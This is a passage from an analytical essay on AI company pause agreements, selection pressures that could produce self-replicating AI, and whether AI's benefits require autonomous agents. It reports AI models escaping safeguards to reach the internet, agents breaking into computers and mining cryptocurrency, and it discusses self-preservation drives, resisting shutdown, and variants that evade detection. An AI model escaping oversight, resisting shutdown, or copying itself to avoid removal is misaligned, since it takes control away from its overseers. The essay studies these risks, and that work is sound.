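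If the original game described AI companies accurately, none of them would slow down alone. Anthropic seemed to confirm this in February, when it weakened its pledge to pause. In July, employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei later adopted the phrase.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August 2026 after incidents involving their models. Siegler wrote that month that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", although there was no formal agreement (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, *Anthropic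 CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

These pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which nobody ever holds back. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence, because a company whose agents have just broken into other people's computers may gain by pausing even if its rivals carry on. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence because nothing forced it. But the delay is short, and UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up part of the lost time.

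At least one large competitor, Google, seems to have kept going while Anthropic held back. Freedom Bunker, a website that mocks Amodei's proposals, says Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases are not evidence that Google supervised its models less carefully.

It is also unclear how much slowing down hurts a company commercially. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges to slow down worried some startup customers. But UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay. It also reports that Anthropic joined a major share index that day, so investors may not have been reacting to the delay.

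### What the companies want from each other

Both companies now describe something like the version of the game that depends on trust. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

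OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI can surpass people, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist admits is hard to compare between companies. Without a reliable measure or an inspector, the plan gives companies little new reason to trust their rivals.

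Amodei's proposals deal with this more directly. In September he suggested that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Rivals could then learn from the evaluators whether the company was keeping its commitments. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that by November he wanted legislation, arguing that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public.

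One of his proposals would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. If a company trained three such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this work for 42 days a year, and a 90-day wait would keep it out for 270. The longer wait gives people more time to find faults, but it also increases what a rival could gain by ignoring the rule.

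It might be illegal for competitors to agree on such limits among themselves. Courts often treat companies that agree to produce less as a cartel, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern about this inside the companies, and UA.News says OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring the slowdown would remove this obstacle and provide the fine.

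### The American government's response

The American government has so far declined to impose a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea two days after Amodei's September essay, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to competition with China and describes Congress as divided and inactive. Rivalry between states also limits how much restraint even a cautious company will support. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

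On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord instead. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each promised four things:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use;
- a team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
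- an independent committee of the board to oversee the process.

At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Outside auditors could make the companies trust each other a little more. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and provides for no common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean report may be less reliable than another's. None of the four promises limits the pace of development, so a company could keep all of them and still race its rivals.

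### Technologies that people gave up

States and scientists have sometimes given up technologies they could have developed. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists generally complied, although the experiments were feasible and could have made their careers. The following year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules, and the research resumed. Competitors can therefore stop for a while without a law, but this pause lasted less than a year and involved a fairly small field whose members mostly depended on public funding.

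Biological weapons are a longer-lasting case. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and most countries have since joined the 1972 convention that bans such weapons. The United States could stop first because it had nuclear weapons and would lose little if a rival carried on. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its own programme, and the convention had no inspections that might have exposed it.

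People who expect a race reply that AI is harder to verify and that more actors can build it. The number of actors matters a lot when restraint depends on trust. Suppose each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping supervision, and just one removing it does as much harm as in the two-company game. With one rival, a company can be 90% confident that the rival will keep supervision. The chance that all rivals keep it falls to 53% with six and 48% with seven, and 48% is too low for restraint to be worthwhile.

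Verification might be possible even between hostile states. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that agreement among democracies isn't enough, and recommends drawing on decades of arms control to design checks that work when countries distrust each other. Such checks would be much easier for a self-replicating industry than for a self-replicating software agent. A software agent can fit on a laptop, and thousands of people might be able to release one. An industry would need mines, power stations and chip plants, which satellites can see and few states or companies could build. Checking whether its owner could still switch it off would be harder, because inspectors would have to go inside and test the switch.

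## Whether selection would produce self-replicating AI that nobody intended

An inspector can test whether an owner still controls an industry, but not whether the owner will later lose control through small changes that nobody chose. Natural selection has produced bacteria that survive antibiotics and rats that survive poison, although nobody wanted either. If selection acts on AI in the same way, it might produce AI that spreads and resists removal, even if every developer tried to avoid it.

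### The conditions for selection

Natural selection needs three things, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Individuals must vary, new individuals must resemble the ones they came from, and some variants must leave more descendants than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI meets all three conditions. He relies partly on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes, in biology or elsewhere:

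Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and a bar means an average. The first term is selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers changes in the trait between an individual and its successors, including copying errors, learning and deliberate editing.

As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 agents are awkward to switch off. Owners therefore keep them longer, and their number grows by 10% a month while the number of other agents stays the same. Their share rises from 10% to 10.9% after one month and to about half after 23 months. But if developers also fix one in ten of the awkward agents every month, the share falls to 9.8% in the first month and keeps falling. A trait that selection favours can therefore still disappear if people correct it faster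 than it spreads.

| | Inherited variation | Unequal reproduction | Who decides what gets copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models that companies sell | Yes | Yes | Developers and customers |
| Typical computer worm | Very little | Yes | Nobody, once its author releases it |
| EternalSeedBox | No, every server installs the same code | Yes | A fixed rule about money |
| Spore.fun agents | Yes, through random changes to settings | Yes | Coin buyers, under the developers' rules |

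AI easily meets Lewontin's conditions when people do the copying. Companies build different models, reuse code and data from earlier ones, and drop those that sell badly. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft based its replacement on the same technology as its rival Chrome. But no browser ever copied itself, so meeting the conditions isn't evidence that AI will become self-replicating. Systems that copy themselves are most likely to fail the variation condition.

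### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks thinks competition may let selection shape AI more than its designers do, because companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that don't. He also thinks selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it may earn more and attract more imitators. Companies may keep an agent because removing it would disrupt their daily operations. An agent that only seems useful may spread as widely as one that is useful.

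Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess two decades later, was more capable but much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but poor evidence that they will give up control, since AlphaZero was no harder to switch off than Deep Blue.

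He also defines selfishness very broadly. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a cash machine can be selfish, and AI could become steadily more selfish while its owners kept complete control of it.

In *Incentives and Selection*, the pseudonymous blogger DragonGod (2023) complains that people often argue that an AI could have a dangerous trait but don't show that the trait would be profitable or that training selects for it. This is a fair criticism of the argument that competition would produce self-replicating AI. A bookkeeping agent that moved to another host whenever a customer cancelled would quickly lose its other customers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped some of its training rather than rewarding them for spreading.

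### Selection by users and selection by survival

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* by comparing AI with domestic animals. An article in Human Progress explains that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders don't let dogs that attack people breed, so dogs evolved to be friendly. In the same way, Boudry expects developers to select helpful AI even in a highly competitive race, as he argues in a talk, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*

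Two biologists and an AI researcher make a similar distinction but are more worried. In their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what reproduces, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. According to *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller and colleagues, they disagree mainly about how close AI is to evolving uncontrolled.

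Selection by users probably works against independence, because people keep using systems that follow instructions and stop when told to. But users can select only for what they notice. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen. Regulators wanted cleaner cars but rewarded cars that passed official tests, and Volkswagen installed software that reduced emissions during those tests and let them rise on the road.

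In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also argues that a model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds. The second claim seems too strong, because if customers prefer a model that flatters them, the company will probably train the next one to flatter them too. But flattery only keeps customers paying for a system and doesn't help it run without them.

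When AI systems copy themselves and people can only hunt for the copies, selection depends on which copies survive, and removal favours those that are hardest to find. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a warning that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AI escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

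It may be hard to tell when a system has moved from one kind of selection to the other. A company might let its agents start copies of themselves to handle busy periods, then stop checking each copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable, repeatable way to decide when a system is evolvable enough to need special controls. Without one, a regulator might notice the change only after the copies had begun to spread.

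Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. He also points out in a comment on his website that computer viruses and worms have circulated since the 1980s without taking over the internet. That history is reassuring about simple programs, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A random change to a worm's code usually breaks it, and worms that disguise themselves mostly change their appearance rather than what they do. An agent that can write and test code could make changes that work.

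### Drift in machinery that sustains itself

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen go further than Hendrycks. They argue that once machinery can learn and can produce all its own parts, selection will eventually defeat any attempt to control it. Their argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, runs roughly as follows:

1. Machinery that sustains itself keeps learning new code and making new parts, so its components vary.
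2. Each component affects its surroundings in more ways than anyone intended. A cooling pump, for instance, may also warm a river.
3. Some of these effects help the component, or others like it, to stay in use or multiply.
4. Components with such effects become more common, even if no person or machine wants this.
5. A control system can correct only the effects it can measure and predict, whereas selection acts on all of them.
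6. So the machinery drifts towards whatever maintains and multiplies its components, whatever goals it began with.
7. Machines can operate in conditions that would kill people, so this drift eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

The argument assumes that self-sufficient machinery already exists, so it gives no reason to think that anyone would build such machinery. But it does suggest that automation might not stay under its owner's control. Landry and Ellen think that even a single, unified AI would be at risk, because its components could compete with each other, as cancer cells do with the rest of a body.

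The fifth step is the most doubtful. Nobody could predict every effect of a large industry, but a controller may not have to. For example, an owner who wants ten million robots can count them and scrap any extras without knowing why they appeared.

Landry and Ellen could answer that the counting equipment is also made of components that might drift. That is possible, but whether it matters depends on how fast the equipment drifts compared with how fast somebody repairs it. They give no rate for either, so their argument better supports a risk that may grow with time than their conclusion that the drift is unavoidable.

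### Copying without errors

A more basic objection is that computers can copy files almost perfectly, whereas a human child has dozens of mutations that neither parent had. A program can check each copy of itself against a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, and delete any copy that doesn't match. With a good 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged copy has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of passing.

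If a million agents each made a copy every hour for a billion years, they would make about 10^19 copies. Even if every copy were damaged, it is extremely unlikely that any would pass the check. All the agents would then have the same inherited traits, so the first term of the Price equation would be zero and selection could not change those traits. An agent might still multiply through luck, but its descendants would be no more likely to multiply than those of any other agent.

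This addresses accidental mutation, but AI has other sources of variation. An agent may store what it learns and pass that memory to its copies. Developers may also want agents to improve. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly modify their own components, sometimes including the part that decides what to modify. People may set limits, but the process runs without human involvement. Error correction would then preserve each change the agent made.

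Deliberate changes could also produce useful traits much faster than random ones. A statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says AI could inherit traits its predecessors acquired and improve itself by design. According to Stuff, a technology website, the researchers think a language model could work out which abilities it needs in order to replicate, then find code that provides them. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up useful genes from other bacteria.

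Designers could let agents learn without letting them evolve. Each new copy could start from the same verified original, without anything its parent had learned, or a person could approve each improvement before it went to every copy. The first method wastes experience and the second takes time, but an owner who values control might accept either drawback.

Exact copying would be less attractive to someone who had released an agent to survive on its own. If every copy is identical, a hosting company that learns to recognise one can recognise them all, so the copies would need to vary to keep escaping detection. Exact copying is therefore more practical for systems whose owners are protecting them than for systems that people are trying to remove.

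### How fast selection works and who could stop it

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly because millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. But selection can't act until some versions of a program have survived better than others. If survival depends on paying next month's rent, that takes a month, even if the program is rewritten a thousand times an hour.

If a trait begins in one individual in a million and gives a 10% advantage per generation, it takes about 145 generations to reach half the population. Among programs that copied themselves every hour, this would take six days. Among agents that needed 50 days to save for each copy, it would take about 20 years, and among factories that each built one copy a year, 145 years. Owners of physical industry would therefore probably have much longer to notice drift than people fighting a fast-spreading program, although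 the software that runs factories could evolve faster than the factories.

These figures assume that the useful trait already exists. Evolution may need far longer to produce a new, complicated one. Boudry thinks natural selection could eventually give AI systems drives of their own, including an instinct for self-preservation, but only after millions of rounds of reproduction and selection. An AI that could design the necessary changes might need far fewer rounds.

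Müller and colleagues want people to control AI reproduction centrally, and the HUN-REN statement says this control must be "absolute and complete." Suppose each unauthorised copy makes 100 attempts to copy itself, and the authorities block 99.9% of them. Each copy then leaves an average of 0.1 successors, so the population dies out. But a variant that evades detection half the time leaves 50 successors and spreads rapidly.

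Such a variant might never appear if the population stays small. If one attempt in a billion produces it, and unauthorised copies make only 10,000 attempts before they die out, the chance of it appearing is about 1 in 100,000. Ten trillion attempts would produce about 10,000 such variants on average. Imperfect control can therefore work if it starts early, but it might fail once the population is large.

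One coordinated AI system might be able to suppress selection even better than a government could. It could compare all its components with approved designs and destroy those that multiplied without permission, much as an immune system destroys some cancers. It would also have no rivals of its own kind pressuring it to cut these checks. But if the checks failed, a single world-spanning system would have no replacement, whereas other animals survive when one dies of cancer. The system would also need goals that led it to suppress selection, which can't be assumed.

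### Copying as a means to an end

AI could also come to copy itself without evolution. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other computers, copy itself and acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. It wouldn't need to value survival for its own sake to do this, because it can't win games while it is off, more computers let it calculate further ahead, and copies protect it against the loss of any one machine.

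*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), Omohundro's later version of the argument, adds that such a system would want to spread its copies widely so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Whether copies also help it achieve more depends on how its goal is worded. Even with copies, the original would usually want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

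Hendrycks's argument depends on a varied population, many generations and traits that help systems spread. Omohundro's applies even to a single system, provided it plans ahead and pursues its goal beyond the task it was given. The behavior Omohundro describes could also weaken the selection Hendrycks describes, because an AI with a fixed goal would have a reason to prevent its copies from changing, which would leave less variation for selection to act on.

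Boudry objects that the "goals" of present AI systems are narrow targets with no sense of self behind them, and that a model does nothing until somebody asks it to. This describes a chatbot well but is less convincing for an agent that runs for weeks and works out its own intermediate steps. The experimental agent that left its test environment to mine cryptocurrency obtained resources without being asked to, although one case doesn't show that most agents would do the same or go on to copy themselves.

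### Whether an AI would trust its successors

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would hesitate to improve itself, because a more capable successor with different goals could threaten both people and the AI that made it. People often assume otherwise because self-improvement seems as useful for most goals as self-preservation.

Giving the successor the same training objective wouldn't solve this, because an AI may learn to pursue something that only resembles its objective. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a simulated world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with more keys than chests, it went on collecting keys it didn't need.

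Salib imagines an AI that developers train to make paper clips but that comes to care about bending metal. It trains a better successor with the same objective, and the successor learns to cast the clips instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but to the first AI it is a dangerous rival that uses up metal without bending it.

Salib thinks an AI would probably recognise this danger before it could improve itself, and would learn to improve itself before it could make a successor share its goals, so it would wait. Current systems don't seem to hesitate. Claude leads about a quarter of the research at Anthropic, which uses that research to build Claude's successors. But Claude does this work because people tell it to, and it may not have the kind of lasting goals Salib means.

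Salib's argument is much weaker against exact copies, as he partly acknowledges. A copy starts with the same goals as the original and is no more capable, so it poses less of a threat. He still gives two reasons for caution. Large groups, such as governments and companies, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. And if an AI's goal refers to itself, copies can become rivals. For example, if the original's goal is that it bends as much metal as possible itself, each copy's goal is to do the bending itself, so it competes with the original for metal.

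He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. But rewarding an AI for its own work doesn't necessarily give it a goal about itself. A programmer whose employer pays only for her own working code may still care more about whether the program works than about who wrote it. An AI that cared about results in this way could gain a lot from copying itself and lose little.

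If Salib is right about improvement but not about copying, a cautious AI would make exact copies of itself and avoid changing them. That would also slow evolution, because the copies would vary little. But if people were finding and removing the copies, the AI would have to choose between exact copies, which would share its goals but be easier to catch, and altered copies, which might escape but might also develop different goals.

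## Whether the benefits claimed for AI require it

If nobody built AI that could sustain and copy itself, people wouldn't have to hunt for unauthorised copies of it. How much a society would lose by refusing to build such AI depends on whether the benefits people expect from AI require it. A benefit might require copying, self-funding, self-repair or full self-production, and the AI's owner might be able to keep control of the ability required.

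### What the advocates promise

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the best-known case for AI's benefits to medicine and science. He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one very capable model. The AI company would make and pay for the copies, using the computers it trained the model on. The copies would run experiments by directing laboratory equipment or people, and wouldn't need to earn money for their computing or make their own chips.

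Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that goods and services should get cheaper if machines do the work, because wages make up much of the price of most things. His example is solar-powered robots that build a house from materials they dig up nearby, for little more than the cost of renting the robots. These robots would still have an owner, since customers rent them. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman imagines a first million humanoid robots that run the whole supply chain and build more robots, chip plants and data centres. That comes close to full self-production, but the owners would not have to give up control.

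Clean energy mostly needs better designs and cheaper construction, but it sometimes also needs software that acts faster than people can. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists described a program that adjusted the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor thousands of times a second. Nobody could have approved each adjustment, but each run lasted only seconds, and people looked after the reactor. Space development is the only claimed benefit whose advocates explicitly ask for self-replicating machines, as Musk does in his proposal for a self-growing city on the Moon.

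| Benefit | Copying | Self-funding | Self-repair | Full self-production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and science | Yes, by the operator | No | No | No |
| Cheaper services | Yes, by the operator | No | No | No |
| Cheaper goods and clean energy | Robots that build robots would help | No | Would help | No, factories can trade |
| Industry on the Moon or Mars | Would help | No | Would help a lot | Only if supplies from Earth stop |
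| Settling other star systems | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these benefits requires an AI to fund itself. An AI that looks for medicines would find as many if a laboratory paid its running costs as it would if it earned the money itself. It might find more with a laboratory's funding, since an AI that had to earn its own money would have little reason to work on malaria, whose victims are mostly poor.

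Amodei and Altman run companies that sell AI, so their essays are weak evidence that the benefits will arrive. The essays are better evidence of what the benefits would require, because neither man has an obvious reason to leave out an ability his company would have to supply.

### What AI has discovered so far

Of AI's major successes, protein-structure prediction needed the least independence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for about 200 million proteins. The program receives a protein's amino-acid sequence, returns a predicted shape with an estimate of its reliability, and stops. People chose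 the problem and supplied the training data, some 170,000 structures from half a century of laboratory work. They still have to test whether a drug that fits a predicted shape helps patients.

AI companies now want agents that take part in the whole research process. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jonah Cool, who calls AlphaFold incredible but says putting AI into a team's daily work is different.

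The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is a test of how much independence such agents need. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the company gave its agents a single brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

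One report described an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits beside a long row of repeated DNA, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. An AI agent found the repeats while reading the raw DNA.

The agents had considerable freedom to make their own decisions, for less than a day. They completed about 44 sessions an hour, but Anthropic provided the computers and no agent had to keep running after the search ended. People also supplied five examples of the enzymes, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026). Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, Hindustan Times reports.

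*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, concludes that language models can notice anomalies and start biological discoveries by themselves. But the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it can edit genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that some outside experts considered the work early and incremental.

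Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished drafts with Claude while using it for research. He suspects Anthropic may have trained later models on them. Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used his work, and says Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. Two groups could easily have found the same pattern in public data. But if Mestre is right, the search is much weaker evidence that agents can make discoveries without people.

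Agents can also order experiments. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two models designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets, with little human help after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked, though the rate varied by target from zero to 90%. Adaptyv Bio tested them in an automated laboratory where both people and agents can submit designs online. An agent can therefore get physical results without a scientist doing the lab work by hand, but Adaptyv owns the machines and can refuse an order.

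OpenAI's mathematical work looks more like answering questions. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. A model doesn't need its own money to produce a proof this way, and a company can run it 4,000 times without letting it copy itself.

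People contributed less to these results than to OpenAI's earlier work. They prepared the manuscripts for ten earlier results with the model's help, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This time they edited at least one of the main write-ups. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so it is hard to tell how much guidance the model had. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself.

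Checking the manuscripts has been slow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign, and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release say their involvement doesn't validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

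Some of the manuscripts are so badly written that experts can't follow them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A model that paid for its own servers and copied itself would only have produced more manuscripts like these. Mathematics would gain more from clearer proofs and more formal checking, and a bounded tool can provide both.

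### AI without lasting aims

Several researchers have proposed getting the benefits of advanced AI from systems that have no lasting aims. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. To develop a vaccine, one service might suggest molecules, another predict their side effects and a third plan the trials. Each would have a budget and a deadline, and people would choose between the plans. Drexler argues that AI services could even speed up AI research. Separate services would propose designs, train models and test them, so no single system would have to improve itself.

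But several services chained together can behave like an agent even if none of them does so alone. A company in a hurry may also remove the person who passes work from one service to the next. Drexler makes a good case that bounded services would be enough to deliver the claimed benefits, but gives less reason to expect that people will keep them bounded.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would develop theories that explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. A biologist could ask which of a hundred molecules were most likely to block a virus and then test the best few. The paper also proposes using the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

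A short program could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal, then carrying out that action. So the design would protect people much better against an AI that developed its own goals than against someone who wanted to give it goals.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks tools that lack the full combination could provide most of what people want from AI. Examples include AlphaFold, which is extremely good at one task but doesn't act, and driverless cars, which act alone but only drive. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train or run a model.

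In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control people hand over, and argue that the risks grow with each step. They object only to the highest level, where an agent writes and runs its own code without limits that people have set. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a huge Soviet missile attack and officers found the mistake by checking other sources.

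The enzyme search would fare differently under each of these proposals. It fits Drexler's scheme, since it had a brief, a budget and an end. Bengio's system could have judged which sequences looked odd, but something else would have had to run the search. Aguirre's rules might exclude it, because a capable, general model worked alone for most of a day. Mitchell and her colleagues would probably want limits on the software the agents wrote for themselves. A society could therefore reject the stricter proposals, keep its research agents, and still refuse to build AI that sustains and copies itself without an owner.

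### Gwern's reply

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools, which only give advice, will lose to agents, which act directly. He reasoned that a competitor who uses an agent will be faster and cheaper because it doesn't have to wait for a person to act on the AI's advice. He also argued that an agent should learn faster than a system that receives whatever data people give it, because an agent can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run next and which calculation deserves more time.

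Google's data centres illustrate the economic part. In 2016 a DeepMind system began recommending settings for the cooling equipment, and staff carried them out. By 2018 Google had let the system adjust the equipment itself, partly because following its recommendations took so much work. The enzyme search supports the other part. Yoon and colleagues point out that a conventional program finds only the features it was written to look for, whereas their agent found repeats that nobody had mentioned.

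Gwern is probably right that a strict ban on agents would lose some of the benefits. How much is lost depends on where people stay involved. Suppose an agent runs 200 one-hour experiments in sequence, and a person takes four hours on average to approve a request. If every experiment needs approval, the project takes 1,000 hours instead of 200. If the person approves 20 experiments at a time and lets the agent choose them, it takes 240 hours. Batch approval keeps most of the speed, and the person can still stop the project after any batch.

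The reply is much weaker as an argument for self-replication. Gwern's reasoning does extend to copying, since an agent may use its computers better if it decides when to start extra copies. But the owner can let it do so within a budget, as Anthropic let its agents open new tasks. An agent with an owner can still learn by acting and seeing the results. At Google, the system that controlled the cooling saved energy even though staff could take back control at any time. An agent with no owner would have to spend some of its effort earning money and avoiding removal, which would leave less for the work.

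Gwern's argument is therefore more relevant to whether somebody could build a self-sustaining AI than to whether anyone needs one. If companies everywhere use agents that handle money and rent servers for weeks at a time, someone who wants to release an agent without an owner will find most of the work already done.

### The nanotechnology precedent

There was a similar argument about nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build products by putting atoms in place. A single assembler would work far too slowly to make anything visible, so it would copy itself, and its copies would do the same, until trillions could work together. Drexler also warned that escaped assemblers might consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

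By 2004 he had concluded that nobody needed such machines. *Safe exponential manufacturing*, which he wrote with Chris Phoenix, described a desktop factory with tiny fabricating machines fixed in rows. The smallest would make tiny parts, and larger ones would join them into bigger pieces and then a finished product. The factory would receive purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside. Its owner could use it to make another factory, and the two could then make two more, so output could grow as fast as with free-living assemblers.

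A free-living replicator would need much more equipment to move around, find raw material, break it down, get energy from whatever was available and carry a full description of itself. The equipment would take up space and slow production, so Phoenix and Drexler saw little incentive to build one. They accepted that somebody could build one deliberately, with great difficulty, and recommended a ban. They considered weapons made with nanotechnology a more serious problem, because these would be easier to build and would attract more money.

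The first part of this reasoning carries over well to AI. Drexler had assumed that a machine must replicate freely to be productive, but it turned out that a design could achieve the growth without replicating freely. A robot factory that makes robot factories on its owner's orders is the same idea on a larger scale. Specialised machines with outside suppliers should also usually outperform machines that do everything themselves, for the same reason that few car makers still own iron mines.

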